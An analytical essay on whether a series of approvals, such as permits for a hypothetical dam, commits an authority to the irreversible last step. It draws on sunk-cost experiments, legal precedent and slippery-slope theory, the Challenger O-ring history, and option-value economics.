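Self-justification can't be the only cause. Arkes and Blumer repeated the question about the plane with an imaginary company, Acme Airlines, so that students were judging someone else's decision. Sixty-four per cent still thought Acme should finish its plane, and only 5 per cent thought it should start one. When students imagined running the company themselves, 85 per cent had favoured finishing, so having made the decision may strengthen the preference. Conlon and Garland told some students that they had made the original investment and others that they were newly hired consultants. This made no difference, though Conlon and Garland admitted that a short written scenario probably didn't make anyone feel very responsible.

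Arkes and Blumer thought people were trying not to look wasteful. They asked students to imagine they had cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, but could eat only one. Of those who didn't pick the cheaper dinner, 76 per cent had no preference and 24 per cent chose the $5 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of three later experiments by Arkes, reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, people rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

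Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the distress of a loss equals its square root, and an investor who has lost 40 can either stop or pay 10 more for a one-in-five chance of getting 50 back. The average total loss is 40 either way. Stopping causes a distress of about 6.3, while continuing causes an average distress of 5.7 (a four-in-five chance of 7.1), so the investor continues. If the same person had lost nothing yet, the bet would offer a one-in-five chance of gaining 40 and a four-in-five chance of losing 10. If the pleasure of a gain also equals its square root, the average pleasure from winning is 1.3 and the average distress from losing is 2.5,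 so the investor would refuse.

The past loss matters here only because the investor still counts it. Someone who had written off the 40 would see an ordinary bet and decline it. Conlon and Garland's results are also hard to explain with prospect theory. Under the theory, larger sunk losses should make people more willing to continue, but students were no more willing after spending $9 million than after spending $1 million. Being closer to completion also had the same effect when the competitor's product was inferior, so students didn't need to feel that they were losing.

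People may also continue because they expect things to improve. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, noted that people can often recover a loss by committing still more, which can start a cycle. In Arkes and Blumer's study, students who had already spent money on the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 among those who had not. This seven-point difference seems too small to explain why most of one group went ahead and most of the other refused. The students may also have raised their estimates to fit a decision they had already made.

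There is less evidence that fear of regret makes projects harder to stop. In a 2007 study, people escalated their commitment more when they were responsible and might later find out that they had been wrong to stop. Dhanda and colleagues tried to repeat the study and found no such effect.

Some people persist because others will think better of them for it. In experiments by Umphres (2020) with 2,754 American adults, observers rated people who kept investing in something as more competent, warmer and more confident than people who stopped, provided there had been an earlier investment. The preference reversed when there had been none, so observers weren't simply admiring boldness. A member of the authority could therefore know that the dam is a poor project and still expect voters to punish her for abandoning it. Teaching her about sunk costs would do little to change her vote, because she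 would already understand them.

A manager who recommends continuing a project may have interests that differ from the company's. Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions*, tested a situation in which managers knew things their employer didn't and had an incentive to shirk. Continuing a failing project could then be rational for the manager even though it looked irrational from the employer's side. For example, a dam's chief engineer may know that the water is worth less than the company claims and that his job will end when construction does. He then has good reason to keep building, even if his judgment isn't biased.

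### When carrying on is sensible

Researchers who write a scenario can make sure the project is a bad one, but officials rarely know whether theirs is. A poor result may be a passing setback, and nothing in Staw's exercise proved that the weaker division would stay weak. Staw inferred bias from the difference between students who had chosen that division and students who hadn't, because the decision to fund it was little evidence of bias on its own.

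Arkes and Blumer discussed a similar problem with waiting for a bus. If a bus comes every twenty minutes and none has come for fifteen, the next is at most five minutes away, so it would be foolish to leave, even though someone who stays may seem trapped by the minutes already wasted. If a strike has begun, the same fifteen minutes are a sign that no bus is coming. A licensing authority that has waited years for a dam to become profitable needs evidence other than the length of the wait to know which of these situations it is in.

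Bad news can also deserve less weight when it comes late. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, proposed judging a project by the expected return on the money still to be spent, which changes over the project's life. Suppose a project costs 90 and should bring in 100, but the company then learns that it will probably bring in only 50. If the news arrives before any money is spent, the project would lose 40, so the company should not start it. If the news arrives after 30 has been spent, the company would have to spend another 60 to get 50, so it should stop. If it arrives after 60 has been spent, the company would need only another 30 to get 50, so it should finish. An observer who saw only that the company continued after the expected benefit halved might wrongly accuse it of escalation.

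Quitting may also cost money, since the company might owe its contractors compensation or have to make an abandoned wall safe. Companies can also make the opposite mistake and give up too soon. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that wrongly persisting with a failing product and wrongly abandoning a promising one had different effects on how managers escalated their commitment to the next project. So a body's readiness to stop a project may depend partly on which mistake it made last time, as well as on the project itself.

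### When the decider is an approver

Most of these experiments put the participant in the position of an investor. A licensing authority usually hasn't paid for the dam, but that only partly protects it from the same effect. The students who judged Acme Airlines had no stake in it, and most of them still wanted it to finish the plane. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Christopher Olivola in which people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. An authority might similarly feel that refusing would waste the company's money, even though the company took the risk knowingly.

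Some applicants have counted on approved projects becoming harder to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear executive who explained around 1981 that the industry's "trick" was to start building plants before their opponents noticed. By the time anyone challenged a licence, the industry would have built so much that "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer called this reasoning irrational, however compelling it might seem. They were right if he meant only that the money was already spent. But if a nearly finished reactor would produce power worth more than the remaining costs and risks, even an unbiased regulator might let it open, and the executive's plan would still work.

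An approver also depends on the applicant for much of its information. *The Consequences of Completion* reports three studies, one of them on groups, and links a project's nearness to completion both to further investment and to decision makers' willingness to conceal bad news about it. A company whose dam is nearly finished may therefore withhold a worrying test result when the authority most needs it. The authority could then reason well from the file and still approve a dam it would have refused had it known all the facts.

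An official who signed the earlier permits has a personal reason to persist, but it is unclear how strong that reason is. The recent replications suggest something between no effect and a modest reluctance to drop one's own choice. Their participants risked nothing by changing their minds, though. An official might have to explain to a newspaper why she let a company build a wall that she now says it can't use. If Umphres is right about observers, she has some cause to worry. A member who voted against the foundation has the opposite incentive, since refusing the flooding would vindicate her vote.

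Researchers have observed escalation in groups as well as in individuals. How far a committee corrects it probably depends on the cause. If the cause is self-justification, it mainly affects the members who approved the earlier stages, and the rest can outvote them. If the cause is that the project is nearly finished, it affects everyone. Even a member who joined last month, and has no earlier vote to defend, can be swayed by a report that a dam is 90 per cent complete.

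## When does an earlier approval count as a reason for the next?

By the day of the last vote, the company's lawyer can point to three signed permits and argue that the authority has already decided in the dam's favour. A member might answer that the money already spent is gone and that she has no wish to save face. The lawyer could agree and still insist that a public body ought to be consistent. On this argument, the earlier approvals are themselves a reason to approve the flooding, regardless of how they affected its costs or the members' feelings.

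### What a precedent can require

A precedent is an earlier decision that someone treats as a reason for deciding a later case the same way. In *Precedent* (1987), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why this is an unusual kind of reason. A judge who follows an old decision because its reasoning convinces her could have used the same reasoning if nobody had decided the old case. Precedent makes a difference only when she would otherwise have decided the other way. Schauer used this point to distinguish precedent from analogy in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*. People choose analogies because they find them helpful, but a binding precedent constrains even a decision-maker who thinks it was wrong.

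The usual reasons for letting an earlier decision constrain a later one are fairness, saved effort and reliance. In a staged approval, the earlier permits all went to the same applicant for different things, so the company can't complain that anyone else got better treatment. Fairness would help the company if the authority had let a rival flood a similar valley the year before. Saved effort is a good reason not to test the rock again at every hearing, but it doesn't justify skipping the value of the village, which no earlier hearing considered. Reliance is more promising, because the company poured concrete after the authority said it could.

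In 1999, the English Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could live in a particular care home for the rest of her life. English courts generally enforce an expectation like hers only if the promise behind it was clear and unqualified. A foundation permit contains no promise about water, and a company that knew it still needed a fourth permit took a risk. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that an agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but may have to explain itself more fully if people have relied on the old policy.

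The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on whether arguments from precedent have rational force or, if they do, why. Staszewski (2023) argues in *A Deliberative Democratic Theory of Precedent* that a court that follows a mistaken decision may undermine the rule of law it hoped to protect, though he thinks a presumption in favour of precedent may still be useful. If granting the foundation permit was a mistake, consistency with it is a poor reason to approve a larger step that would also be a mistake.

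Even someone who accepts precedent has to decide which cases it covers. The usual answer is to treat like cases alike, a maxim that Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls nearly empty until someone supplies a standard of likeness. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, give the example that an orange is like a banana and a banana is like a cigar, but an orange isn't therefore like a cigar, because the first likeness is in origin and the second is in shape. Similarly, the road and the foundation are alike because both belong to the dam project, while the foundation and the flooding are alike because both change the river. Neither likeness shows that a reason for building the road is also a reason for flooding the village.

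The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* offers a more useful test, under which one decision sets a precedent for another if its justification would also justify the other. The authority allowed the survey because it committed nobody, and the road because the farmers wanted one. Neither reason justifies the flooding, which commits everybody and which the farmers never asked for. If the authority allowed the foundation because the company could still remove it, the flooding's irreversibility alone puts it outside the precedent.

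In law, "distinguishing" means finding a difference that takes a new case outside an old decision. Stevens (2016) discusses why this is hard to explain if a precedent simply lays down a rule, since a judge who adds an exception seems to be changing the rule. An authority would have this problem if its foundation permit said "the dam may proceed subject to safety checks", but not if it said "concrete only". Schauer's article on precedent advises decision-makers to consider future cases as well as past ones, because the reason they give today may govern a case they haven't yet seen.

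### How approval spreads further than its reasons

The authority's lawyers may correctly distinguish the flooding from the earlier approvals but still fail to persuade the public or the members. Volokh describes one way this can happen, the "attitude-altering slippery slope", in which people infer that something is right because it is legal. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably think it dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after asking experts. Likewise, a townsman who has never read a geology report may conclude from three permits that the dam is sound.

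Volokh suggests that people more readily treat an earlier approval as a reason for the next when they have no strong views on the subject, trust the institution, find the question complicated, and tend to defer to established practice. He calls these conjectures plausible but unproven. If he is right, the permits would change few minds in the village, where people feel strongly, but would have more effect in the town downstream, where far more of the voters may live.

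People can also infer more from a decision than the institution decided. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court let the police record the numbers a person dialled without a warrant. Its three main reasons were that the numbers revealed little about the conversation, that callers knew phone companies kept such records, and that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they hand to a third party. When Congress debated similar tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, both sides mostly assumed that *Smith* was right and argued about how far the internet resembled a telephone. Volokh notes that they no longer discussed the second reason, which was about how telephones worked. He thinks that reason might have defeated the comparison, because it didn't apply to the internet.

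Limits are especially easy to forget after several decisions, because each decision has different limits but all of them point in the same general direction. Volokh's example is intellectual property. Copyright doesn't cover facts, and other rights have their own exceptions, but some people remember only that the law lets owners restrict what others may say. The same could happen with the dam permits. One required the company to avoid an orchard and another capped the height of the wall, but five years later most people could remember only that the authority approved three permits.

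Courts sometimes use earlier steps as a formal argument for the next one. In *Baker v. State* (1999), the Vermont Supreme Court held that the state had to give same-sex couples nearly all the legal benefits of marriage. The state had defended its policy partly by claiming that children do better with a mother and a father. The court answered that the legislature had contradicted this claim by already allowing same-sex couples to adopt. Volokh observes that people had earlier dismissed the idea that modest gay-rights laws would lead to such a result, and that many would welcome it. In the dam case, an authority that refuses the flooding to save the rare plant would be vulnerable to the same kind of argument if it had let the road destroy half the plants without comment.

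Psychologists have found a more general preference for what already exists. Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and colleagues reported in 2009 and 2010 that students preferred a degree requirement described as already in force to an alternative, and more strongly if it had supposedly been in force longer. People also rated acupuncture more favourably the older they thought it was, across ages from 250 to 2,000 years. In a related survey, Americans were more supportive of torturing prisoners if they read that the practice was more than forty years old than if they read that it was new.

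This preference doesn't clearly help the company. Until the last vote, the unflooded valley is what exists, and it is much older than the permits. The effect would favour the flooding only if people already saw the dam as part of the landscape and refusal as the change, which may well happen once there is a wall across the river. The 2009 experiments also suggested that people who imagine an event come to think it more likely and then rate it more favourably, so years of seeing the lake on maps might also make people somewhat more willing to favour the flooding.

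Earlier approvals can also change which option looks moderate. In one experiment that Volokh describes, people split evenly on whether a basic or a mid-range camera was the better deal. When researchers added an expensive model, people favoured the mid-range camera over the basic one by more than two and a half to one. Flooding the valley was the most extreme proposal at the first hearing, but if the company mentions a second, higher dam at the last hearing, the original one looks like a compromise.

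### Steps too small to contest

Unlike the routes described so far, which change what people think, Volokh's small-change tolerance works even when people give the matter no thought. He imagines a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban would affect crime much, so most voters ignore it or go along with whatever respected politicians and newspapers recommend. Anyone who fights hard over such a small matter looks like an extremist. Journalists make this worse because they would rather report the first step in a series than the seventh.

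Volokh quotes Barbara Fass, a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault rifles. She said that gun control had to happen "one very small step at a time", so that by the time people noticed, it would have gone further than they wanted. Her remark shows only that she expected the method to work. Volokh accepts that people sometimes object more to a series of small changes than to a single shock.

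Courts can drift in the same way. If earlier judges imposed liability in four similar situations, a busy judge may assume that liability also covers everything between them, and be sceptical only of a case that is very different. Rizzo and Whitman list a process of this kind, in which each case looks close enough to the last one and the last one is already law, as "sorites with precedent", after the paradox of the heap.

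In *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument* (2011), Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treated the strength of a slippery slope argument as depending on how probable the feared outcome is and how bad it would be. In their experiments, people found the argument more convincing when the first case and the feared case were more alike. Their explanation is that counting a borderline case as part of a category extends the category's boundary, which makes it easier to include a case slightly further out.

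How far the boundary moves depends heavily on what people compare each new case with. Suppose an authority has approved a 10-centimetre rise in a reservoir's seasonal limit as "minor", and will call a new rise minor if it is at most 10 centimetres larger than the standard of comparison. A company always asks for the largest rise it can get. If the standard is the latest approval, the company will get rises of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, and a full metre on the tenth approval. If the standard is the average of all earlier approvals, the rises will grow more slowly, to 20, 25 and about 28 centimetres, and reaching a metre will take more than 4,500 approvals. If the standard is the first approval, no rise will exceed 20 centimetres. These figures are invented, but they show that an authority can follow precedent at every step and reach very different outcomes depending on which precedent it uses.

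Earlier findings can also combine into a conclusion that nobody has accepted. Rizzo and Whitman use the term "separately validated propositions" for a process in which people accept different claims in different settings, then find it hard to resist an argument that combines them. In a committee, a different majority may accept each claim. Suppose nine members decide at separate hearings whether the town needs the water, whether this valley is the best site, and whether the village can be fairly compensated. Three members reject only the first claim, three reject only the second, and three reject only the third, so each claim passes by six votes to three. The company then argues that the dam follows from what the committee has already found. But no member believes all three claims, and if all three are necessary, a single vote on the dam would have failed by nine to nothing. Legal theorists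 call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also happen on a court with several judges.

### The O-rings before *Challenger*

Before each space shuttle flight, NASA's managers formally certified that the shuttle was ready. Its two booster rockets were built in sections, and two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint between sections. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. The designers intended the first ring to hold back the burning gas and the second to serve as a backup. The gas was not supposed to damage either ring. After most launches, ships recovered the boosters from the sea, and engineers from NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, took them apart.

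| Flight | What engineers found | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (November 1981) | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 10th (February 1984) | Erosion of about 0.04 inches in two joints | Allowed flights to continue because they expected at most 0.09 inches and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 missing |
| 12th (August 1984) | Soot behind a main ring at the nozzle, so gas had passed it | Accepted it |
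| 15th (January 1985) | Soot behind main rings in two joints between sections, after the coldest launch so far | Noted that cold made leaks more likely, but called the condition acceptable |
| 17th (April 1985) | A main ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had damaged the spare | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before every later flight |

Engineers found less serious damage on other flights, and by 1985 they were finding damage after most launches. The standard had shifted from no erosion to erosion within limits based on tests and experience. In 1981, NASA would very likely have refused to approve a booster whose seals would regularly burn up to a third of the way through.

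The reviewers had laboratory tests and calculations, and they could point to a particular cause for some of the damage. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and this seemed to blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. But the reviewers also treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He also objected to the claim that the rings had a safety factor of three, which was based on erosion reaching only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. The rings were never supposed to erode, so they had no such margin, and the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

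Survival is some evidence of safety, though much less than it feels like. If a joint had a 4 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, 24 flights in a row would still have about a 38 per cent chance of returning safely. So the 24 safe returns before *Challenger* was lost could rule out a joint that failed far more often than that, but not one that would fail about once in every 25 flights. Volokh describes a similar error in politics, where people credit a new law with an improvement that had another cause and then support a stronger version.

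The next launch, on the morning of 28 January 1986, was also forecast to be much colder than the earlier ones, with the temperature close to freezing. Thiokol's engineers had seen the worst leakage between sections after the January 1985 launch, when the rings were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius). The night before the 1986 launch, they recommended waiting until it was at least that warm, because cold rubber is stiff and might not seal in time. NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees, so the temperature seemed to make little difference.

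Both sides looked mainly at flights with damage. The commission later counted the undamaged flights too, and found damage to the rings between sections on all four of the coldest flights, at 63 degrees or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. In a 1989 statistical analysis, Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure at 31 degrees, compared with about 2 per cent at 60. The company's engineers didn't have that analysis on the night, and their charts did not make the pattern clear. After NASA's managers challenged them, Thiokol's managers met privately and withdrew the recommendation. A joint in the right booster leaked at launch, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

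In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular view that they had recklessly and knowingly broken them. She called what happened the "normalization of deviance" and described a sequence that repeated over the years. A sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged the higher risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance then became part of the evidence for the next. Because people further up received short summaries, they saw a series of properly resolved problems.

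Some people at Thiokol still saw the damage as abnormal. In July 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe with loss of life. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the final recommendation, and a vice president signed it instead. Critics therefore argue that Vaughan understated individual responsibility. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought her emphasis on culture hid the role of power, since managers under schedule pressure overruled engineers who understood the danger. Boisjoly also said that NASA had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove that it was safe.

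These objections seem right about the last night, but they are weaker against Vaughan's account of the previous four years, when many of the same engineers helped write the findings that the damage was acceptable. NASA's managers could use those findings against the engineers. Another reason for caution is that scholars chose this case because it ended in disaster. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and reviewers accepted many other oddities that never hurt anyone. It is hard to say how often normalization is dangerous and how often it is ordinary engineering without knowing how reviewers handled those other oddities.

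NASA's earlier acceptance of O-ring damage made the launch in the cold look like a continuation of past decisions. It didn't strengthen the case for launching, and officials still had the formal power to stop it. An official who asked only whether the damage so far was acceptable would find four years of approvals, but none of them covered a launch with O-rings near freezing.

### Does agreeing to each part mean agreeing to the whole?

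Permission for each of several steps isn't automatically permission for all of them together. A doctor may allow a patient to take either of two painkillers but not both. Someone who accepts a 2 per cent risk of a crash on one flight hasn't thereby accepted the 40 per cent risk of a crash over 25 such flights. So the company's separate permits don't by themselves give it permission for the dam. It needs some further reason to think that whoever granted them also agreed to the result.

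The earlier approvals arguably did count as reasons for the next. Suppose the authority's members were competent, had accurate information at every stage, and knew from the first day that the company meant to flood the valley. Suppose also that the villagers could speak about the flooding at every hearing. The members then had four chances to object to the whole project, and a decision upheld through four hearings may deserve more confidence than one made in an afternoon. Meanwhile, the town has stopped looking for another source of water because it expected the dam, and nobody warned it against relying on the dam. Members who stayed silent while this happened share some responsibility for it.

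That case depends on conditions that staged approval often doesn't meet. In the first example, the chairman kept the flooding off the agenda, so the members never voted on the dam as a whole, and the villagers could sit through every meeting without having their objection heard. If different offices had issued the permits, each might have been competent to judge the rock, the road or the concrete, but none might have had the authority to decide on the loss of a village, and combining their approvals wouldn't have given them that authority.

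Concealing the final aim is worse, because it makes even the separate approvals doubtful. Rakosi's partners in the Hungarian coalition agreed to one measure at a time while his party discussed its final aim only in closed meetings. If the dam company hid its plan to flood the valley and applied to lay the foundation for a footbridge, the authority agreed only to a footbridge and would owe the company little if it later refused to let the valley be flooded.

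Some cases fall in between, where the applicant hid nothing and the approvers didn't think about the project as a whole. Here reliance gives the company a claim, but probably not a claim to flood the valley. If the authority misled the company into building the wall, the company has lost money, which can be repaid. The villagers' loss is harder to repair, and they didn't mislead anyone. A member can therefore accept that the authority treated the company badly, vote to compensate the company, and still refuse the last permit.

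An earlier approval can count as a reason for the next if someone entitled to refuse the whole project considered it with accurate information and could realistically have said no. Later permits can then carry out that decision, and people who disliked it may still have to accept it as legitimate. Without such a decision, the last vote is the first decision on the whole project, however many permits came before it. The authority may still approve the flooding, but it has to justify doing so by the current state of the dam and the valley.

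### Can't the authority always stop later?

Someone who opposes the road because it may lead to the flooding is making a slippery-slope argument. The obvious reply is that the authority can build the road and refuse the flooding. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because it accuses the opponent of treating future decision-makers as machines that can't help doing wrong. Volokh repeats a version, attributed to the English legal historian Frederic Maitland, that mocks people for fearing a sound decision today because they might have to draw a sound distinction tomorrow.

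By then, other people may be voting, or the dam may have become too costly to stop. But the objection fails even when the authority's members and powers stay the same. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), Schauer compared people who draft rules to people who are trying to give up smoking and keep no cigarettes in the house. They know that they will have "weaker moments" when they can't apply a distinction they now understand and support. NASA could have stopped launches on any day in 1985, and its own formal constraint required it to, but a manager signed a waiver each time.

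Rizzo and Whitman also consider the objection that a rational authority would foresee the flooding and refuse the road, as the authority in the dam arithmetic refused the foundation. This is correct, and people use slippery-slope arguments to encourage that foresight. The argument is redundant only for those who have already worked out that the road leads to flooding. A third objection is that the opponent favours the authority's present opinion over its later one, when an authority that wants to flood the valley in five years may know better by then. The later view may be better if the authority has learned something about the rock or the town's needs, but there is no reason to prefer it if the authority has merely grown used to the idea.

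This does not make such arguments good in general. Schauer, like Cornford, pointed out that they normally concede that the first step is harmless. They also concede that it can be distinguished from the "danger case", the later decision they warn about, so they depend entirely on a prediction that the first will lead to the second. Rizzo and Whitman say that a complete argument needs an acceptable first decision, an unacceptable later one, and a process that makes the second more likely once people accept the first. In *Collin v. Smith* (1978), an American appeals court supplied all three when it struck down a ban on a Nazi demonstration in Skokie, Illinois, home to many Holocaust survivors. The court reasoned that if the state could forbid speech because it caused psychological distress, later courts could hardly object to bans on speech that caused anger or dispute. The process was legal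 reasoning, since the same justification would cover the later bans.

That may be why lawyers take slippery slope arguments more seriously than logic textbooks do. Stevens (2023), in *Precedent Slippery Slopes*, argues that they form a special type and are often strong where precedent operates. A judge who accepts a justification gives later judges a reason to extend it, but a licensing authority that isn't bound by its earlier decisions gives its successors a weaker reason. The same argument therefore needs more support when applied to such an authority.

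*Living on a Slippery Slope*, by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, is more sceptical. He warns that slippery slope arguments persuade people even when the details are vague or missing, and that a better argument can usually make the same point. An opponent of the road might do better to say that it will bring loggers into the valley, which anyone can check, than to say that one thing leads to another. Critics have also made a slippery slope argument against using such arguments, saying that anyone who accepts weak ones may end up rejecting every change. David Enoch's 2001 article is titled "Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope". Volokh gives the example of a police force, which could gradually lead to a police state and has done so in some countries, but which most people sensibly accept.

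Refusing an early step can also make the feared later step more likely. If the authority refuses a harmless road because it fears the flooding, the farmers may elect members who will approve anything. Counting past cases won't easily settle how often slippery slopes are real because, as Rizzo and Whitman note, a persuasive warning may stop people from taking the first step, so the predicted outcome never occurs. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh advises against either dismissing such arguments as paranoid or accepting them uncritically.

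At the road hearing, an opponent who argues only that roads lead to dams gives the authority little reason to refuse. Her case is much stronger if she can show that the road will let the company start the foundation before anyone has voted on flooding the valley, and that the authority has never rejected a project with its foundation in place. The authority could still approve the road and address her objection by putting the flooding on the same day's agenda.

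## When is it right to decide an irreversible matter in stages?

The best argument for staged approval is that it lets a body postpone the one decision it can't reverse until it knows more. With more evidence, it can be right to approve a project that it was right to refuse five years earlier. If the authority decides on the road and the flooding on the same day, its members have to judge the flooding before anyone has drilled into the rock. They might refuse a dam that would have served the town well, or flood a valley that can't hold water.

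Suppose the valley lies on limestone, which may be full of cracks. If the rock is sound, the region gains 100 from the dam, after subtracting all the costs and the loss of the valley. If the rock leaks, the region loses the valley, gets little water, and is worse off by 100. Geologists put the chance of sound rock at 0.4. The dam's expected value is therefore 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and an authority that had to decide immediately should refuse it.

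Now suppose the company could drill test holes for 10 and find out for certain whether the rock is sound. The authority can allow the drilling and approve the dam only if it is. There is a 40% chance that the rock is sound and the region gains 100, before the cost of drilling. Otherwise the project stops and the region loses only that cost. Drilling first is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = +30. If the rock proves sound, the authority will approve a dam it would have refused without the test, although its members value the water and the valley exactly as they did before.

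### Why the bar is higher now than later

The chance to learn should also make an authority slower to approve a project that already looks worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered how much of a stretch of wild land to develop today if development is permanent and people will later know more about its benefits. Leaving land wild has an extra value because it can still be developed later, and this value doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

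This extra value is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD uses the narrower term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists who study business investment have a similar concept, and *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two concepts are related.

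Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often. In the dam example, suppose the chance of sound rock is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Building immediately is then worth +20, so a planner who looked only at the average would build. But drilling first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = +50, which is 30 more.

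If drilling were impossible, the authority should approve the dam whenever the chance of sound rock was above 0.5. If drilling is possible, it should approve the dam without drilling only when that chance is above 0.9, because the risk of a leak is then too small to justify spending 10 on drilling. Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve explain that the bar is higher because whoever invests now gives up the option of investing later with better information, so the expected return has to be well above the break-even point.

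However, waiting can do too much harm. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the new information. With a 0.6 chance of sound rock, this condition would be met if the town's water shortage did more than 30 in harm during the drilling.

Henry's result, known as the irreversibility effect, applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices like the flooding. It is less certain when a decision-maker can choose any amount in between and the benefits don't rise in proportion to the amount chosen. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

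The test holes must also be informative enough to be worth their cost. If their results were correct only eight times in ten, drilling first would be worth +10 instead of +30, and at seven times in ten it would be worth nothing. If only a full reservoir could show whether the rock leaked, the authority would learn nothing by waiting and should refuse. Real projects have many more stages and possible results. *Managing Incremental Commitment* acknowledges that analyzing them rigorously is often impractical, and suggests alternatives such as simplified decision trees or a fresh analysis at each step.

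### When bad news doesn't stop the project

The drilling is worth 30 only if the authority will refuse the dam when the rock leaks. People do seem willing to keep their options open while they wait for information. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), participants took a less irreversible position when they expected to learn more, as Henry's result predicts. But that shows only that people are cautious before the news arrives. Some experiments on escalation suggest that people may give bad news too little weight once a project is under way.

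Let *m* be the probability that the dam goes ahead after bad news. With the original 0.4 chance of sound rock, the chance of bad news is 0.6, and going ahead then loses 100. The expected loss from this momentum is 60*m*, so staging is worth 30 − 60*m*.

| Chance of going ahead after bad news (*m*) | Value of staging | Chance that an approved dam has sound rock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | 100% |
| 0.25 | +15 | 73% |
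| 0.5 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.75 | −15 | 47% |
| 1 | −30 | 40% |

At *m* = 0.5, staging is no better than refusing. When *m* is between 0.5 and 5/6, staging is worse than refusing but better than building immediately. At *m* = 1, the authority approves the dam whatever the drilling shows, so the region loses the 20 it would have lost by building immediately, plus the 10 it spent on the holes.

The last column shows how much a villager who hasn't read the survey can infer from the approval. If the authority always stops after bad news, its approval proves that the rock is sound. If it never stops, the chance of sound rock is still 40 per cent, the same as before drilling. Both authorities would have held the same hearings and issued the same permits, so the villagers might consider both decisions equally legitimate, even though only one authority's decision depended on the survey.

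Momentum does more damage when the project is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of sound rock were only 0.2, drilling would be worth +10 to an authority that always heeded the result. But bad news would come eight times in ten, so staging would be worth 10 − 80*m*, which falls to zero when *m* is one in eight. The stronger the initial case for refusing, then, the more reliably the authority must refuse after bad news. It also takes less momentum to make staging worthless when the survey is less accurate. With the original odds and test holes that are right eight times in ten, staging is worth 10 − 40*m*, which falls to zero at *m* = 0.25.

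An authority can also have a good reason to go ahead after bad news if stopping has become expensive. Suppose the drilling permit came with a contract that made the region pay the company if the dam didn't go ahead. Even if the authority always stopped after bad news, staging would be worth 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 18 if the payment were 20, and nothing if it were 50. If the payment were more than 100, the authority would lose less by building a dam it knew would leak than by stopping.

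If an authority's record suggests that its own *m* is above 0.5, it should refuse permission to drill, even though the holes harm nobody. For example, if it had gone ahead with eight of the last ten projects that received a bad survey, *m* might be about 0.8 and staging would be worth −18. Refusal is correct here, although Cornford mocked committees that refused a harmless step because they didn't trust themselves with the next one. An authority that could become better at stopping would gain more by improving than by refusing.

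### Partners who can't take anything back

Two parties may both want a joint project and still refuse to commit to it all at once, because each fears the other will take the benefit and give nothing in return. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied such partners in a model where nobody learns anything. In each period, both choose how much to contribute. A contribution makes the giver worse off and the other partner better off, and neither can ever reduce what they have already contributed. The paper's examples include disarmament, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed, and expensive equipment for reducing pollution.

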